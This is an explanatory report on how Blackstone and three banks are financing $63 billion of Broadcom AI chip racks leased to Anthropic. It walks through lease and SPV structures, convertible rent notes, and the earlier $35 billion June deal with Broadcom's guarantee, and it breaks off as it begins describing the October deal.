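# The $63 Billion Financing of Broadcom AI Chips for Anthropic

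## The companies involved and how leased AI chips are financed

On 26 October 2026 the investment firm Blackstone and three banks, Bank of America, Citi and Morgan Stanley, announced $63 billion of financing for computing equipment that the AI company Anthropic will use ("the October deal"). The money goes to a new company with no other business, which will buy AI chips and networking equipment from the chipmaker Broadcom and lease them to Anthropic. The parties expect the first deliveries in 2027. These details come from their joint press release, Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026). *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion*, a Reuters article published by KSL, counts the October deal among the largest debt deals of the AI buildout.

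Anthropic will rent these chips rather than own them, and it is not the borrower of the $63 billion. The lenders expect to be repaid, with interest, from Anthropic's rent. Much of the argument over the deal, including the complaint that Broadcom is helping to pay for its own sales, depends on how reliable that rent is and who bears the loss if the payments stop.

### Who does what

Anthropic develops the Claude family of AI models and sells access to them, mainly to businesses. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) puts the company's revenue for the first half of 2026 at $16.28 billion, about 80% of it from business customers who pay according to how much they use. An S-1 is the registration statement a company files with the US securities regulator before it sells shares to the public. Anthropic's became public on the day of the October deal.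 Training models and answering customers' requests both take a great deal of computing power. In the October deal, Anthropic is the tenant, which means it pays to use the chips.

Broadcom, which also has a large software business, develops and sells the chips. It does this through its custom chip work, in which it builds a chip to one customer's specifications. Its *Form 10-K*, the annual report for the fiscal year that ended in November 2025, lists custom AI accelerators among its products, along with the switches and other parts that connect them. An accelerator is a chip that does the arithmetic of AI much faster than an ordinary processor can. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, referred in CRN's *Broadcom Q4 2025 Earnings* to "XPUs, as we call those custom accelerators".

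Besides being the seller, Broadcom has promised to support the value of the equipment for the benefit of the senior lenders. Reuters described this promise as, in effect, a significant guarantee.

Google and Broadcom together design the best-known XPU, the tensor processing unit (TPU), a chip for neural networks. Google began using TPUs in its own data centers in 2015 and has rented them to outside customers through its cloud service since 2018. The chip is built mainly to multiply large tables of numbers at low precision, and it lacks the circuitry for drawing images that graphics processors (GPUs) like Nvidia's still have. Google sets the architecture. Broadcom turns it into a design that a factory can make, contributes the high-speed data links between chips, and manages production at outside manufacturers such as TSMC in Taiwan. Broadcom has committed to designing and supplying future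 generations of the TPU through 2031, according to Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom expands Anthropic deal to 3.5GW of Google TPU capacity from 2027*.

The chips in the October deal are presumably TPUs, which Broadcom counts as a type of XPU. The parties called them XPUs in their press release, but they also said the deal is part of a previously announced agreement with deliveries from 2027, and Tom's Hardware described Broadcom's supply agreement with Anthropic as one for TPUs.

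Large AI models run on many chips at once. Google's seventh-generation TPU, Ironwood, comes in clusters of up to 9,216 chips that work as one machine. The chips sit in racks, cabinets that also hold networking and cooling equipment. Broadcom sells TPUs by the rack and Anthropic leases them by the rack, so "chips" in accounts of the deal usually means complete racks.

Google is not among the parties that announced the October deal, but it has other ties to Anthropic. It rents computing power to Anthropic, has invested in it, buys its products and competes with it (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*).

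Bank of America, Citi and Morgan Stanley are arranging the senior loans, the part of the debt with the first claim to repayment. Arrangers of a loan this size negotiate its terms, commit to providing the money and, very often, find other investors to take over parts of it afterwards. Blackstone is the sole provider of the committed junior debt, which is repaid after the senior loans. Unlike a bank, Blackstone takes no deposits. It says it manages nearly $1.4 trillion for institutions and individuals, and some of that money goes into loans that it negotiates privately with borrowers. Such firms can take more risk than banks usually want, and they charge borrowers for doing so.

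### Why lease a chip instead of buying it

An AI company that needs more computing power can rent it from a cloud provider, buy its own chips, or lease chips that someone else has bought for it. Anthropic has mostly rented, chiefly from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also compete with it. Forlini quotes Anthropic's warning to investors that these suppliers could "prioritize their own compute needs" and might learn how its business works from its orders. These risks make chips that serve only Anthropic more attractive.

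Buying the chips would require Anthropic to pay the full price upfront. A lease spreads the cost over the years in which the chips generate revenue, leaving the company more cash for salaries, research and unexpected expenses. Two figures from the S-1, cited in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026), show how heavily Anthropic relies on leases. The company spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026. By the end of June, it had signed leases worth about $321.4 billion that had not yet begun.

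A data center takes a long time to build and lasts for decades, but chips can become outdated in a few years. Anthropic said in its S-1 that its strategy is "to secure data center capacity early while deferring larger accelerator investments." It runs its models on four families of chips (Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPUs, and GPUs from Nvidia and AMD). According to Global Data Center Hub, a building that Anthropic reserves today can take whichever chips arrive when it is finished.

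Over the full term, leasing usually costs more than buying with cash, because the owner of the racks wants to recover the purchase price, less whatever the racks might be worth at the end of the lease, and earn interest. A company without the cash would have to borrow to buy the racks, so it would pay interest either way.

The more serious drawback of leasing is that the rent is fixed. If demand for Claude fell by half, a company that had leased its chips would still owe rent on the idle machines, while one that had bought them outright would not. Anthropic's customers have no matching obligation. Kahn points out that many of them can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. Because the rent is due regardless of demand, it is much like debt, and lenders treat a long lease as a promise of payment that they can lend against.

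### How the lenders get their money back

A special purpose vehicle (SPV), a company that exists for one transaction, borrows from the lenders, buys the racks from the chipmaker, and leases them to the tenant. It passes the rent on to the lenders. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), a study of an earlier chip financing for Anthropic, explains why a separate company is used. Keeping the lease, the racks and the debt in one company lets each party see which payments and equipment back the loans, and who gets paid first. Separate ownership also helps if the tenant goes bankrupt, because the tenant never owned the racks and its other creditors should have no claim on them.

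The SPV's lenders, in turn, normally have a claim only on the SPV's assets, which are some equipment and a lease. The details of the loan therefore matter more than they would if the borrower were a large company with many sources of income.

In an example with invented numbers, an SPV borrows $100 to buy racks. Because the racks keep losing value, lenders prefer amortisation, where the borrower repays the principal (the sum it borrowed) in instalments. They dislike the alternative of receiving only interest for five years and then the whole $100 at once. At 7% interest, five equal yearly payments come to about $24.40 each. The first payment covers $7 of interest and about $17.40 of principal. The SPV then owes $82.60, so the second year's interest is lower and more of the payment goes to principal. It owes $64 after two payments and nothing after five. To make these payments, the SPV must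 collect at least $24.40 a year in rent, before any other costs.

Now suppose that the tenant stops paying. A failure to pay what a contract requires is a default, and here one default soon causes another: without rent the SPV cannot pay its lenders. They then turn to the collateral, meaning the property that they may seize and sell if the borrower defaults. In this case it is the racks. (They might also find a new tenant for them, if anyone wants them at a decent rent.)

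The racks' residual value is the price they would fetch at that point, or at the end of a lease that runs its full term. It is hard to predict for AI chips. Google introduced a new TPU generation every year from 2023 to 2026, and each one makes older chips less attractive. There is also little record of used TPU racks being sold, because for years Google kept the chips in its own data centers and sold only access to them. However, demand for computing power may be so strong that someone will want even old chips. Tan said that Apple and the AI companies Cohere and Safe Superintelligence already use TPUs through Google's cloud, so Anthropic is not the only company that can use them.

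Lenders do not share a loss equally. A lien is a lender's legal claim on collateral, and liens have an order. The holders of first-lien, or senior, debt collect from the sale until they have everything they are owed. Only then do the holders of second-lien, or junior, debt collect anything. Say that $70 of the SPV's $100 is senior and $30 is junior. In the last row of the table the tenant has made two yearly payments before it defaults, and the $36 of principal in them has all gone to the senior lenders. (Real contracts may divide it differently.)

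| When the tenant defaults | Debt outstanding | Racks sell for | Senior lenders collect | Junior lenders collect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any repayment | $70 senior, $30 junior | $80 | $70 | $10 |
| Before any repayment | $70 senior, $30 junior | $50 | $50 | $0 |
| After two yearly payments | $34 senior, $30 junior | $50 | $34 | $16 |

If the racks sell for $80, they have lost a fifth of their value. The senior lenders lose nothing, and the junior lenders lose $20, two thirds of what they lent. If the racks sell for $50, the junior lenders lose everything and the senior lenders lose $20. This is why junior debt carries a higher interest rate, even though both loans depend on the same tenant and the same racks.

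Amortisation considerably reduces the lenders' losses. At the same poor sale price of $50, two years of payments are enough for the senior lenders to recover all their money and the junior lenders about half of theirs. The risk to everyone is greatest when the racks lose value faster than the SPV pays down its debt, so a default in the first year or two may do more harm than a later one.

Rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to pay its debt in full and on time. Debt rated BBB- or better by S&P and Fitch, or Baa3 or better by Moody's, counts as investment grade. Many insurers and pension funds are allowed to hold little or no debt below that level, so an investment-grade loan has far more potential buyers, and the borrower can pay less interest.

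Lenders charge more when they see more risk of loss, and Anthropic has grown fast but has only a short record from which to judge that risk. If a company with a longer history and more varied income promises to cover the loss, the lender goes unpaid only when both companies fail to pay, so it will accept a lower rate. In June 2026, Broadcom's backing allowed the senior debt in an earlier chip financing for Anthropic to obtain investment-grade ratings, which lowered the cost of borrowing, according to Bloomberg reporting in TNW's *Broadcom seeks more than $60bn in debt to fund AI chips*.

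## How Anthropic came to lease Broadcom's chips, October 2025 to April 2026

Anthropic at first rented TPUs through Google's cloud service. In October 2025, Anthropic and Google announced a large expansion of this arrangement, to as many as one million TPUs. They valued it at tens of billions of dollars and expected it to bring well over a gigawatt of capacity online in 2026. A gigawatt (GW) is a billion watts, roughly what 800,000 American homes draw on average. AI companies express computing capacity in gigawatts because a site's power supply limits how many chips it can run, and because a chip count is a poor measure when each generation is much faster than the last.

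Anthropic was also dealing with Broadcom directly. In December 2025 Hock Tan told analysts that Anthropic was the customer behind a $10 billion order for racks of Ironwood TPUs, and that it had since ordered another $11 billion worth for delivery in late 2026. Broadcom had announced the first order in September without naming the buyer, and many investors had guessed it was OpenAI.

This $21 billion may overlap with the value of Google's October expansion, so adding the two could count some chips twice. Both concern TPUs for use in 2026, and Anthropic's million chips could include some that it bought in racks from Broadcom. Unlike the cloud arrangement, the orders were purchases. Broadcom would deliver complete racks, and Anthropic would pay for them and bear the loss if they later fell in value.

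The two orders, together worth $21 billion, were already large for a company of Anthropic's size. Its run-rate revenue (revenue from a recent short period, scaled up to a full year) was about $9 billion at the end of 2025, so the orders equaled more than two years of sales at that pace. Mizuho analysts expected Broadcom to take in $21 billion of AI revenue from Anthropic in 2026 and twice as much in 2027, Tom's Hardware reported.

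### The April 2026 agreement

On 6 April 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced an agreement with Google and Broadcom for "multiple gigawatts" of next-generation TPU capacity, nearly all of it in the United States, to start coming online in 2027. Anthropic's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, called it "our most significant compute commitment to date". The company cited its growth to justify the size of the deal. Its run-rate revenue had passed $30 billion, more than three times the level at the end of 2025, and the number of business customers spending over $1 million a year had doubled to more than 1,000 in less than two months.

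In a filing with the US securities regulator that month, Broadcom said Anthropic would get access to about 3.5 GW of capacity through Broadcom, starting in 2027. That is close to the power three million homes use. The filing did not include a price. According to Broadcom, the October deal finances part of this capacity.

Broadcom also stated in the filing that how much of the expanded capacity Anthropic consumes depends on Anthropic's continued commercial success. Broadcom may have meant that Anthropic can take less than 3.5 GW if its business disappoints. Or it may have been warning shareholders that a customer in financial trouble cannot pay what it has committed to pay. The second reading fits better with what Anthropic later disclosed about its lease, which is a firm commitment with severe consequences for missed payments. Both readings could be true if the lease covers only some of the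 3.5 GW.

Broadcom takes a risk on either reading, because it has to order parts and manufacturing long before it knows how Anthropic's business will turn out. Broadcom's *Form 10-Q* (2026), its report for the quarter ended 3 May, lists $128.1 billion of purchase commitments that it cannot cancel without penalty. Almost all of this falls in its fiscal years 2027 and 2028, and most is for inventory.

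These purchases serve all of Broadcom's customers. Broadcom counted about $164.6 billion of revenue still to come under binding customer contracts, including a long-term contract for custom AI accelerators signed that quarter. It did not name the accelerator customer, which could be Google as easily as Anthropic. The contracts covered much of what Broadcom was ordering, provided that its customers could still pay.

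### From buying racks to leasing them

How Anthropic would pay for its new TPUs became public only in the autumn of 2026. On 1 October, Reuters reported in *Exclusive-Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*, published by KSL, that Anthropic's prospectus disclosed a $125.2 billion commitment for a five-year lease of TPU capacity. The S-1, of which the prospectus is the main part, became public more than three weeks later. Anthropic will not own the machines it leases, and the commitment is about six times the two 2025 orders combined.

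Anthropic first leased the chips from Broadcom itself. Anthropic filed many of its contracts as exhibits to its S-1. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that, according to these exhibits, an Anthropic subsidiary owes Broadcom a quarterly fee under an equipment lease. The exhibits also include a chip lease. Anthropic redacted commercially sensitive terms, including the price per pod (a large cluster of TPUs), so outsiders cannot easily check whether the rent is high or low for what Anthropic gets.

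The company that leases out the racks can change. In June 2026 Broadcom arranged for an investor to take over certain agreements to buy AI racks, along with the related five-year leases to a customer. Broadcom did not name the customer, but this was the June deal, the earlier financing of chips for Anthropic.

Anthropic probably moved from buying to leasing mainly because of the size of the deal. The $125.2 billion in rent equals more than four years of Anthropic's revenue at the April 2026 pace. Even without the landlord's interest and profit, the racks would have cost far more than Anthropic could pay upfront. Spread evenly over five years, the rent is about $25 billion a year, or $6.3 billion a quarter. The annual rent was still most of Anthropic's run-rate revenue in April, so the company signed on the assumption that it would keep growing fast.

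Broadcom had its own reasons to help. KSL reported that Anthropic should become the largest customer of Broadcom's custom chip business in 2027, and that Broadcom projects AI chip revenue of about $115 billion in fiscal 2027 and $230 billion in fiscal 2028. To double its AI chip sales in a year, Broadcom needs customers who can pay, and few AI companies can do so with their own cash. Nvidia, Broadcom's larger rival, already uses its financial strength to support purchases of its chips. Jay Goldberg, an analyst at Seaport Research, told Reuters that Broadcom "is having to follow suit".

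Broadcom warned shareholders in general terms in its quarterly report that it might "increase our exposure to credit or customer default risks" in support of its strategy. In an ordinary sale, the supplier's exposure ends when the customer pays, soon after delivery, but under a five-year lease it lasts five years unless the supplier transfers the risk to someone else.

Rent on a lease of this kind normally starts when the tenant can use the equipment. For the capacity agreed in April, that means 2027 at the earliest. Rent would then rise in steps as more racks arrive, so the $25 billion a year is only an average. The lease was probably part of the $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet begun at the end of June 2026.

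Anthropic warned in the prospectus that certain payment or performance defaults could make a substantial portion of its lease obligations due immediately, KSL reported. A performance default is a breach of a contractual duty other than payment. Making future payments due early is called acceleration. It is common in long leases and loans because without it a landlord might have to pursue each missed payment separately as it came due.

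If the rent were even and Anthropic defaulted after one year, about $100 billion of rent would remain. If the contract made half of that due at once (a share assumed only for illustration), Anthropic would owe $50 billion after failing to find $6.3 billion for one quarter. The landlord might prefer to negotiate, since pushing Anthropic into bankruptcy could leave the landlord with used racks and a partial payment, but it would negotiate from a strong position.

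### Paying the rent in notes

Under a note purchase agreement with Broadcom, effective from 31 March 2026, Anthropic may pay up to $42 billion of this rent by issuing convertible notes instead of paying cash. A convertible note is a written promise to repay a debt that can be turned into shares, in this case shares of Anthropic. These notes are separate from the loans in the October deal, although the senior part of those loans is about the same size. The agreement took effect six days before the public first heard of the chips, when Anthropic announced the 3.5 GW of capacity.

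Rijo quotes the agreement's central restriction: "in no event shall any amount drawn on a Note be paid in cash." Broadcom therefore never sends Anthropic money that it could spend on salaries or another supplier's chips. When an Anthropic subsidiary owes Broadcom its quarterly fee, Anthropic can issue a note, which Broadcom accepts in place of the rent. This replaces the subsidiary's bill with a debt owed by Anthropic itself. Because the notes cover a fee owed to Broadcom, it is less clear whether they could also pay rent to the SPV in the October deal.

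The $42 billion would cover about a third of the $125.2 billion lease. If Anthropic used the notes evenly, it would pay two thirds of each quarter's rent in cash and the rest in notes. If the contract let it use notes for the whole rent from the start, it could pay no cash rent for about a year and a half, at the average rate of $6.3 billion a quarter. A company that expects much higher revenue later has good reason to want to defer its cash payments this way.

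The notes carry interest of 9% a year. Anthropic does not pay this in cash either; it is added to the principal every quarter and then accrues interest itself. If Anthropic pays $1 billion of rent in notes and leaves them outstanding for five years, the debt grows by 2.25% a quarter for 20 quarters, reaching $1 billion × 1.0225²⁰, or about $1.56 billion. Without compounding it would be $1.45 billion.

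The rate is 13% on notes that Anthropic issues during what the agreement calls a Breach Period. The table shows what $1 billion of rent grows to at each rate, assuming the rate stays the same for the life of the note and nobody repays or converts it. Its time periods are illustrative and do not come from the contract.

| Age of the note | Debt at 9% | Debt at 13% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $1.09 billion | $1.14 billion |
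| 3 years | $1.31 billion | $1.47 billion |
| 5 years | $1.56 billion | $1.90 billion |

The amount Anthropic would owe on the full $42 billion depends on when it issued the notes. If it issued $2.1 billion at the end of every quarter for five years, all at 9%, it would owe about $52 billion at the end, including $10 billion of interest. Issuing the notes earlier would cost more because interest would accrue for longer.

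The notes are an expensive way for Anthropic to borrow. Broadcom charges 9% on them, but sold its own five-year bonds at 4.3% in January 2026. Convertible debt also tends to carry a lower rate than ordinary debt, because the holder may profit on the shares. The high rate suggests that Broadcom sees a real risk of not being repaid. It also means that Anthropic should prefer to pay in cash whenever it has enough, and treat the notes as a reserve.

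The reserve is least dependable in a crisis. According to KSL, Anthropic warned that the same defaults that could bring its rent forward could also limit its ability to use the notes to pay that rent. The 13% rate shows that some borrowing is possible during a breach, so not every problem would close the facility. But Anthropic cannot count on the $42 billion of notes to pay accelerated rent. The notes are better suited to covering rent when the business is sound but its cash arrives somewhat after the rent is due.

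Anthropic also gave Broadcom some security by depositing cash in a restricted account for its benefit in April 2026. Anthropic still owns the cash but cannot spend it freely. It may have to add more in certain circumstances, and this could happen at a bad time, because lenders usually reserve the right to demand more for when the borrower's position has weakened.

Broadcom may name a financing partner for the notes, probably so that someone else provides the money, since Broadcom can't pay its suppliers with notes. At the start of May 2026 it held $19.6 billion in cash, less than half of the $42 billion, and its purchase commitments for fiscal 2027 alone came to $55.2 billion. Its business generated $10.5 billion in cash that quarter, but if Anthropic paid much of its rent in notes while Broadcom was paying for the next racks, a partner who took over the notes for cash would ease the strain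 on Broadcom's cash.

A convertible note can be converted into shares instead of being repaid, which generally benefits the holder when the shares are worth more than the debt. Anthropic withheld several conversion prices from its exhibits, which makes it hard to work out how many shares it might have to issue. Reuters reported that Anthropic's initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public, could value the company at $2 trillion. At that value, $42 billion of notes would convert into a stake of about 2%, or a little over 3% with five years of interest on the full amount. The stake would be larger if the conversion price fell along with the share price.

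A stake of that size would give Broadcom very little control. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a structure in which the founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters and a separate trust will be able to elect a majority of the board. Anthropic also has non-voting shares, held mainly by its strategic business partners. Conversion would mainly let Broadcom share in Anthropic's gains and leave existing shareholders owning slightly less of the company.

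Anthropic had probably issued none of the notes by the latest date for which there is evidence. It said in the prospectus that it did not expect to sell any before completing its IPO, which was still pending on 17 November 2026, when Anthropic filed its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The $42 billion was therefore a limit on what Anthropic could borrow and should not be counted as existing debt.

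The IPO may also reduce the need for the notes. In the amendment, Anthropic proposed to sell about 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each. At the middle of that range, the sale would raise roughly $59 billion before expenses, more than the whole note facility. But Anthropic has many other uses for the money, and its total commitments go well beyond this lease.

### Broadcom as supplier and lender

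Broadcom now supplies equipment to Anthropic and has agreed to finance some of the rent on it. Anthropic told prospective investors that this creates "potential conflicts of interest", which might affect its access to computing power. According to KSL, Anthropic also warned that Broadcom's decisions about pricing and hardware could leave it without enough infrastructure. Companies list many remote risks in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so these warnings are weak evidence that anything has gone wrong, though it is easy to see how the two companies' interests could diverge.

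Price is the simplest example. Broadcom earns more when racks cost more, and a higher price would presumably mean higher rent. A customer who pays cash feels such an increase at once and may look for another supplier, but one who can pay in notes may resist less because it pays the increase later, with interest. But as a lender, Broadcom also has a reason to limit the price, because it does not want its borrower to overpay and run out of money.

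Supply could also cause trouble. Broadcom works with two of Anthropic's competitors, Google and OpenAI. Tom's Hardware noted that its separate program with OpenAI is for 10 GW of custom chips. If factories could not make enough for everyone, Broadcom would have to decide whose racks came first. It might favour Anthropic because it holds Anthropic's notes, and a borrower without chips has less revenue to repay them, but it might equally favour a customer that pays in cash.

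The two roles would be hardest to separate in a dispute. If racks arrived late or worked badly, Anthropic might want to withhold rent until Broadcom fixed the problem. Depending on the contract, that could itself count as a default, and Anthropic would be in a dispute with Broadcom while Broadcom had a claim on its deposit and perhaps held billions of dollars of its debt. Anthropic can shift some work to its Amazon, Nvidia and AMD chips, which gives it some bargaining power, but it would still owe rent on the TPUs.

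## The first chip financing: $35 billion in June 2026

Broadcom had tried the same method on a smaller scale less than five months before the October deal. On 9 June 2026 it announced the AI XPV Platform with Blackstone and Apollo, an investment firm that manages about $1 trillion and owns the insurer Athene. The platform is a plan to finance racks of Broadcom's XPUs for AI companies, and Broadcom (2026) named Anthropic and OpenAI among the intended users. The partners want to finance more than 20 GW of computing capacity through 2028. They began with the June deal, which covers $35 billion for more than 1 GW for Anthropic.

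Lenders had backed only that first $35 billion. Repeating the June deal for all 20 GW would take about $700 billion. Newsquawk's *Broadcom (AVGO) reportedly backs a USD 35bln AI chip order* reports that The Information gave the same figure for the chip purchases Broadcom might end up guaranteeing.

The June racks go to sites run by Fluidstack, a data center company, starting in mid-2026. They are probably separate from the 3.5 GW that Anthropic agreed to in April, which starts arriving in 2027. The $35 billion pays only for the racks. Developers borrowed separately for the buildings, about $15.2 billion across five sites by Epoch AI's count, and Google agreed to absorb part of the loss if Fluidstack stops paying its rent. Anthropic therefore rents the racks from one company and the space for them from another. If lenders had to find a new customer for the racks, they might also have to deal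 with the company that rents out the space.

### The layers of debt

Bloomberg reported the talks on 8 May 2026 in *Apollo, Blackstone Weigh $35 Billion Financing for Broadcom*. It attributed the final terms to unnamed people familiar with the deal, in an article that Communications Today republished as *Apollo wraps up $35B debt to buy AI chips for Anthropic*. The SPV sold three classes of notes and took a small amount of equity, meaning money from its owner.

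| Layer | Amount | Interest rate | Broadcom's guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 notes (senior) | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US Treasuries | Yes |
| A2 notes (senior) | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes |
| B notes (junior) | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No |
| Equity | $0.8 billion | None | No |

The notes add up to $34.5 billion, and the equity brings the total to $35.3 billion, usually rounded to $35 billion. Reports from before the closing describe a slightly larger deal. The Next Web's *Apollo and Blackstone shop a $36bn debt deal* (2026) gives a total of $36 billion, and Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* lists $25 billion of A2 notes, compared with $24 billion in the final deal. That extra $1 billion would bring the total to $36.3 billion, so the $36 billion and $35 billion figures probably describe the same deal before and after a small cut.

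Banks bought the A1 notes. The A2 buyers included Athene, which favors highly rated debt because it must pay its own customers for decades. Apollo's structured-finance unit, Atlas SP Partners, supplied the equity and so effectively owns the SPV. By closing, other investors had taken about half the debt.

The equity is only about 2% of the total. Together with the B notes, it forms a cushion of $5.3 billion, or 15%, that absorbs losses before the senior notes do. If the SPV had spent all the money on racks and Anthropic defaulted before repaying anything, selling the racks for 85% of their purchase price would just cover the senior notes. If they sold for less, Broadcom would have to make up the shortfall. AI chips can easily lose 15% of their value in a year, so an early default would probably cost Broadcom money.

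The SPV draws the debt in about 16 stages over a little more than a year, as Broadcom delivers the racks. Epoch AI expected it to have drawn around $24 billion by summer 2027. This schedule protects the lenders, who never have much money outstanding without equipment to secure it. But they must keep cash ready for later draws and may earn less on it while they wait. Some prospective investors declined for this reason, according to a summary of Financial Times reporting in The Paypers' *Apollo and Blackstone close USD 35 billion chip financing deal for Anthropic*. After each draw, parts of the debt can trade among institutions such as insurers and mutual funds. Webull, citing Bloomberg, put the amount open to those investors by early 2027 at roughly $15 billion.

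The Paypers also reported that investors in the deal were not given early access to Anthropic's finances ahead of its IPO. This mattered less to holders of the A notes, who could read Broadcom's accounts. The B investors lent $4.5 billion without Broadcom's protection, so their interest rate is the best available measure of how much outsiders trusted Anthropic to pay.

### What the guarantee was worth to investors

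The B notes pay 2.75 percentage points more than the A2 notes, though the same tenant and racks back both. Part of that gap reflects the value of Broadcom's guarantee, and the rest compensates B noteholders for being repaid after the senior notes. Epoch AI therefore treats 2.75 points as the most the guarantee could have been worth, which is correct if the quoted rates are the true yields.

Reports differ on the price of the B notes. Bloomberg's sources said they sold at par, or full face value. The Paypers reported that investors paid 98 or 99 cents on the dollar, depending on how much they bought. A discount raises the yield because investors earn interest on a full dollar after paying less than that. If the SPV repays the B notes in equal yearly payments over five years, the yield would be about 8.9% at 99 cents and about 9.3% at 98 cents, compared with 8.5% at par. That would be 3.1 to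 3.5 percentage points more than the yield on the A2 notes.

If the SPV drew all $24 billion of the A2 notes at once and repaid them in five equal yearly payments, each payment would be about $5.66 billion at 5.75% and $6.09 billion at 8.5%. The difference is about $430 million a year, or $2.2 billion over five years, and the A1 notes would add to it. This is an upper limit on the saving, because unguaranteed senior notes would have paid a rate between the two. Anthropic probably receives the saving as lower rent, but Broadcom could keep some of it by charging more for the racks.

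The gap gives a rough idea of how likely investors thought Anthropic was to default. An investor who cared only about average returns would accept a 2.5% yearly chance of losing the whole investment, or a nearly 5% chance of losing half, in exchange for 2.75 extra points a year. Real investors also want to be paid for taking risk and for holding notes that are hard to sell, so their estimate was presumably lower, but they did not treat default as a remote possibility.

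Investors also didn't treat the guaranteed notes quite like Broadcom's own debt. The A1 notes pay 1 point over Treasuries, nearly the same margin as Broadcom's bonds due in 2036 offered in August (1.05 points). But the A2 notes pay 5.75%, against the 4.3% at which Broadcom sold five-year bonds in January. A change in market rates between the two sales may explain some of the difference, and the wait for the draws probably explains more. An A2 holder would also have to go through a default and a sale before Broadcom owed anything, while a holder of Broadcom's bonds has a direct claim on the company.

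### How the first guarantee works

Broadcom and Apollo left the guarantee out of their June press releases. Broadcom disclosed it in its report for the quarter ended 3 May, in a note about events after the quarter. The note refers only to "a customer" and "an investor partner", but as capefearadvisors pointed out in *Anthropic, the financing before the filing*, another part of the same report names Apollo.

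Broadcom says it entered into a backstop agreement on 8 June covering the customer's lease obligations over five-year terms. A backstop is a promise to pay if somebody else does not. The amount covered, at most $29 billion, grows as Broadcom's racks go into service and shrinks as the customer pays its rent.

That $29 billion maximum is $1 billion less than the $30 billion of A1 and A2 notes, but Bloomberg reported that Broadcom covers 100% of what the SPV owes their holders. Both figures can be right, because the SPV should never owe the full $30 billion at one time. If it drew the money in 16 equal monthly stages and repaid each in level monthly instalments over five years, it would have repaid part of the early draws by the time of the last one. It would then owe a little under $27 billion, and less every month afterwards. The $29 billion cap leaves some room for a faster schedule of draws.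 The $25 billion in some accounts is the size of the A2 layer as Apollo and Blackstone first marketed it, not the size of the guarantee.

Broadcom's guarantee must cover principal as well as interest, although The Paypers describes only a promise to cover interest if Anthropic falls short. Broadcom disclosed that it could owe up to $29 billion, while five years of interest on $30 billion, at the A2 rate and with steady repayment, comes to only about $5 billion.

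If Anthropic misses its lease payments for a set period, the SPV sells the racks and uses the proceeds to repay the noteholders. Under the residual value support, Broadcom then pays whatever the A1 and A2 holders are still owed, but pays the B holders nothing. Broadcom can instead take over the lease, pay the rent itself, and look for another company to use the racks. This would be better if computing power were scarce, because a forced sale of thousands of racks tends to bring a poor price and Broadcom knows the other buyers of its chips. In a glut, Broadcom would be paying rent on racks that no other company wanted.

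Broadcom would lose the full $29 billion only if Anthropic defaulted at the worst moment and the racks turned out to be worthless. Bank of America's credit analyst Tom Curcuruto estimated the likely loss in a report of 10 August, summarised in Wallstreetcn's *Concerns Over Debt Risk Prompt Bank of America to Downgrade Broadcom* (2026). He assumed that chip prices fall by 20% a year, and by a further 25% if Anthropic defaults. On these assumptions, Broadcom's exposure peaks at about $26 billion in September 2027, and a default then would cost it about $2.9 billion.

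The estimate holds only if the racks sell for about $23 billion, roughly two thirds of what the SPV paid. This is its weak point because, as the analyst noted, there is no established market for used XPUs. If the racks sold for half their original price, Broadcom would owe about $8.5 billion. Broadcom could pay either that or the estimated amount from the cash its business generated in the quarter before the deal. Bank of America had also helped to place the A2 notes, so it was not a complete outsider.

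### What the guarantee costs Broadcom

Although Broadcom provided a guarantee rather than cash, the rating agency S&P wrote that the transaction would have a "modestly negative impact" on Broadcom's credit and described the backstop as a "debt-like obligation", Newsquawk reported. If rating agencies count such guarantees as debt, each new deal makes Broadcom look more indebted, even though the SPV is the borrower.

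Between early June and August, the extra yield investors demanded on Broadcom's bonds, compared with those of similarly rated chipmakers, also rose by 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points. Bank of America blamed the platform and cut its recommendation on the bonds from "buy" to "neutral". (This was advice to investors, not a credit rating as Wallstreetcn calls it. The rating agencies still had Broadcom at A3 and A-.) Broadcom had about $65 billion of debt in May. If it replaced all of it at the higher yields, it would pay $130 million to $195 million more a year, but many of the bonds don't mature for decades.

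This was a modest cost for a company about to sell some $35 billion of racks, but it could grow quickly if Broadcom guaranteed deals for close to 20 GW. The Information called the June deal a risky move to boost demand for chips, because Broadcom lacks Nvidia's financial resources.

### What the June deal established

Meta had earlier made a similar promise to support the value of its Hyperion data center in Louisiana, in a deal that Morgan Stanley arranged, and the bonds traded in line with Meta's own debt. But Meta was supporting a building for its own use. The June deal showed that investors would accept such a promise from a supplier, for equipment that a young company would use and that might be outdated before the lease ended.

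The June financing also gave later lenders starting prices of 5.75% for a large amount of guaranteed debt and 8.5% for a small amount without the guarantee. It also gave experience to firms that would work on the next deal. Apollo (2026) listed Citi among the banks that arranged the A1 notes, and Bank of America and Morgan Stanley among those that placed the A2 notes. Morgan Stanley was also Broadcom's lead adviser. In October, these three banks arranged the senior loans. Blackstone, which had been Apollo's partner in June, was the sole provider of the committed junior debt, and Apollo was not among the lead lenders.

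The structure stayed the same, but this time Broadcom and its partners stated the support for the senior layer openly in the press release.

Epoch AI expects later financings to become larger and cheaper as lenders see the first ones perform. The October deal was larger, but its lenders committed when the oldest June racks had been in service for at most a few months of a five-year lease, so the June deal could not yet provide a record of payments.

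## The $63 billion deal of October 2026: who lends, who owns and who pays

The October deal repeats the June structure at almost twice the size. An SPV borrows money, buys racks from Broadcom, leases them to Anthropic and repays its lenders from the rent. Banks have taken on the senior loans this time, whereas most of the senior debt in June went to other investors. The junior debt, which Broadcom's guarantee does not cover, is about four times as large as in June.

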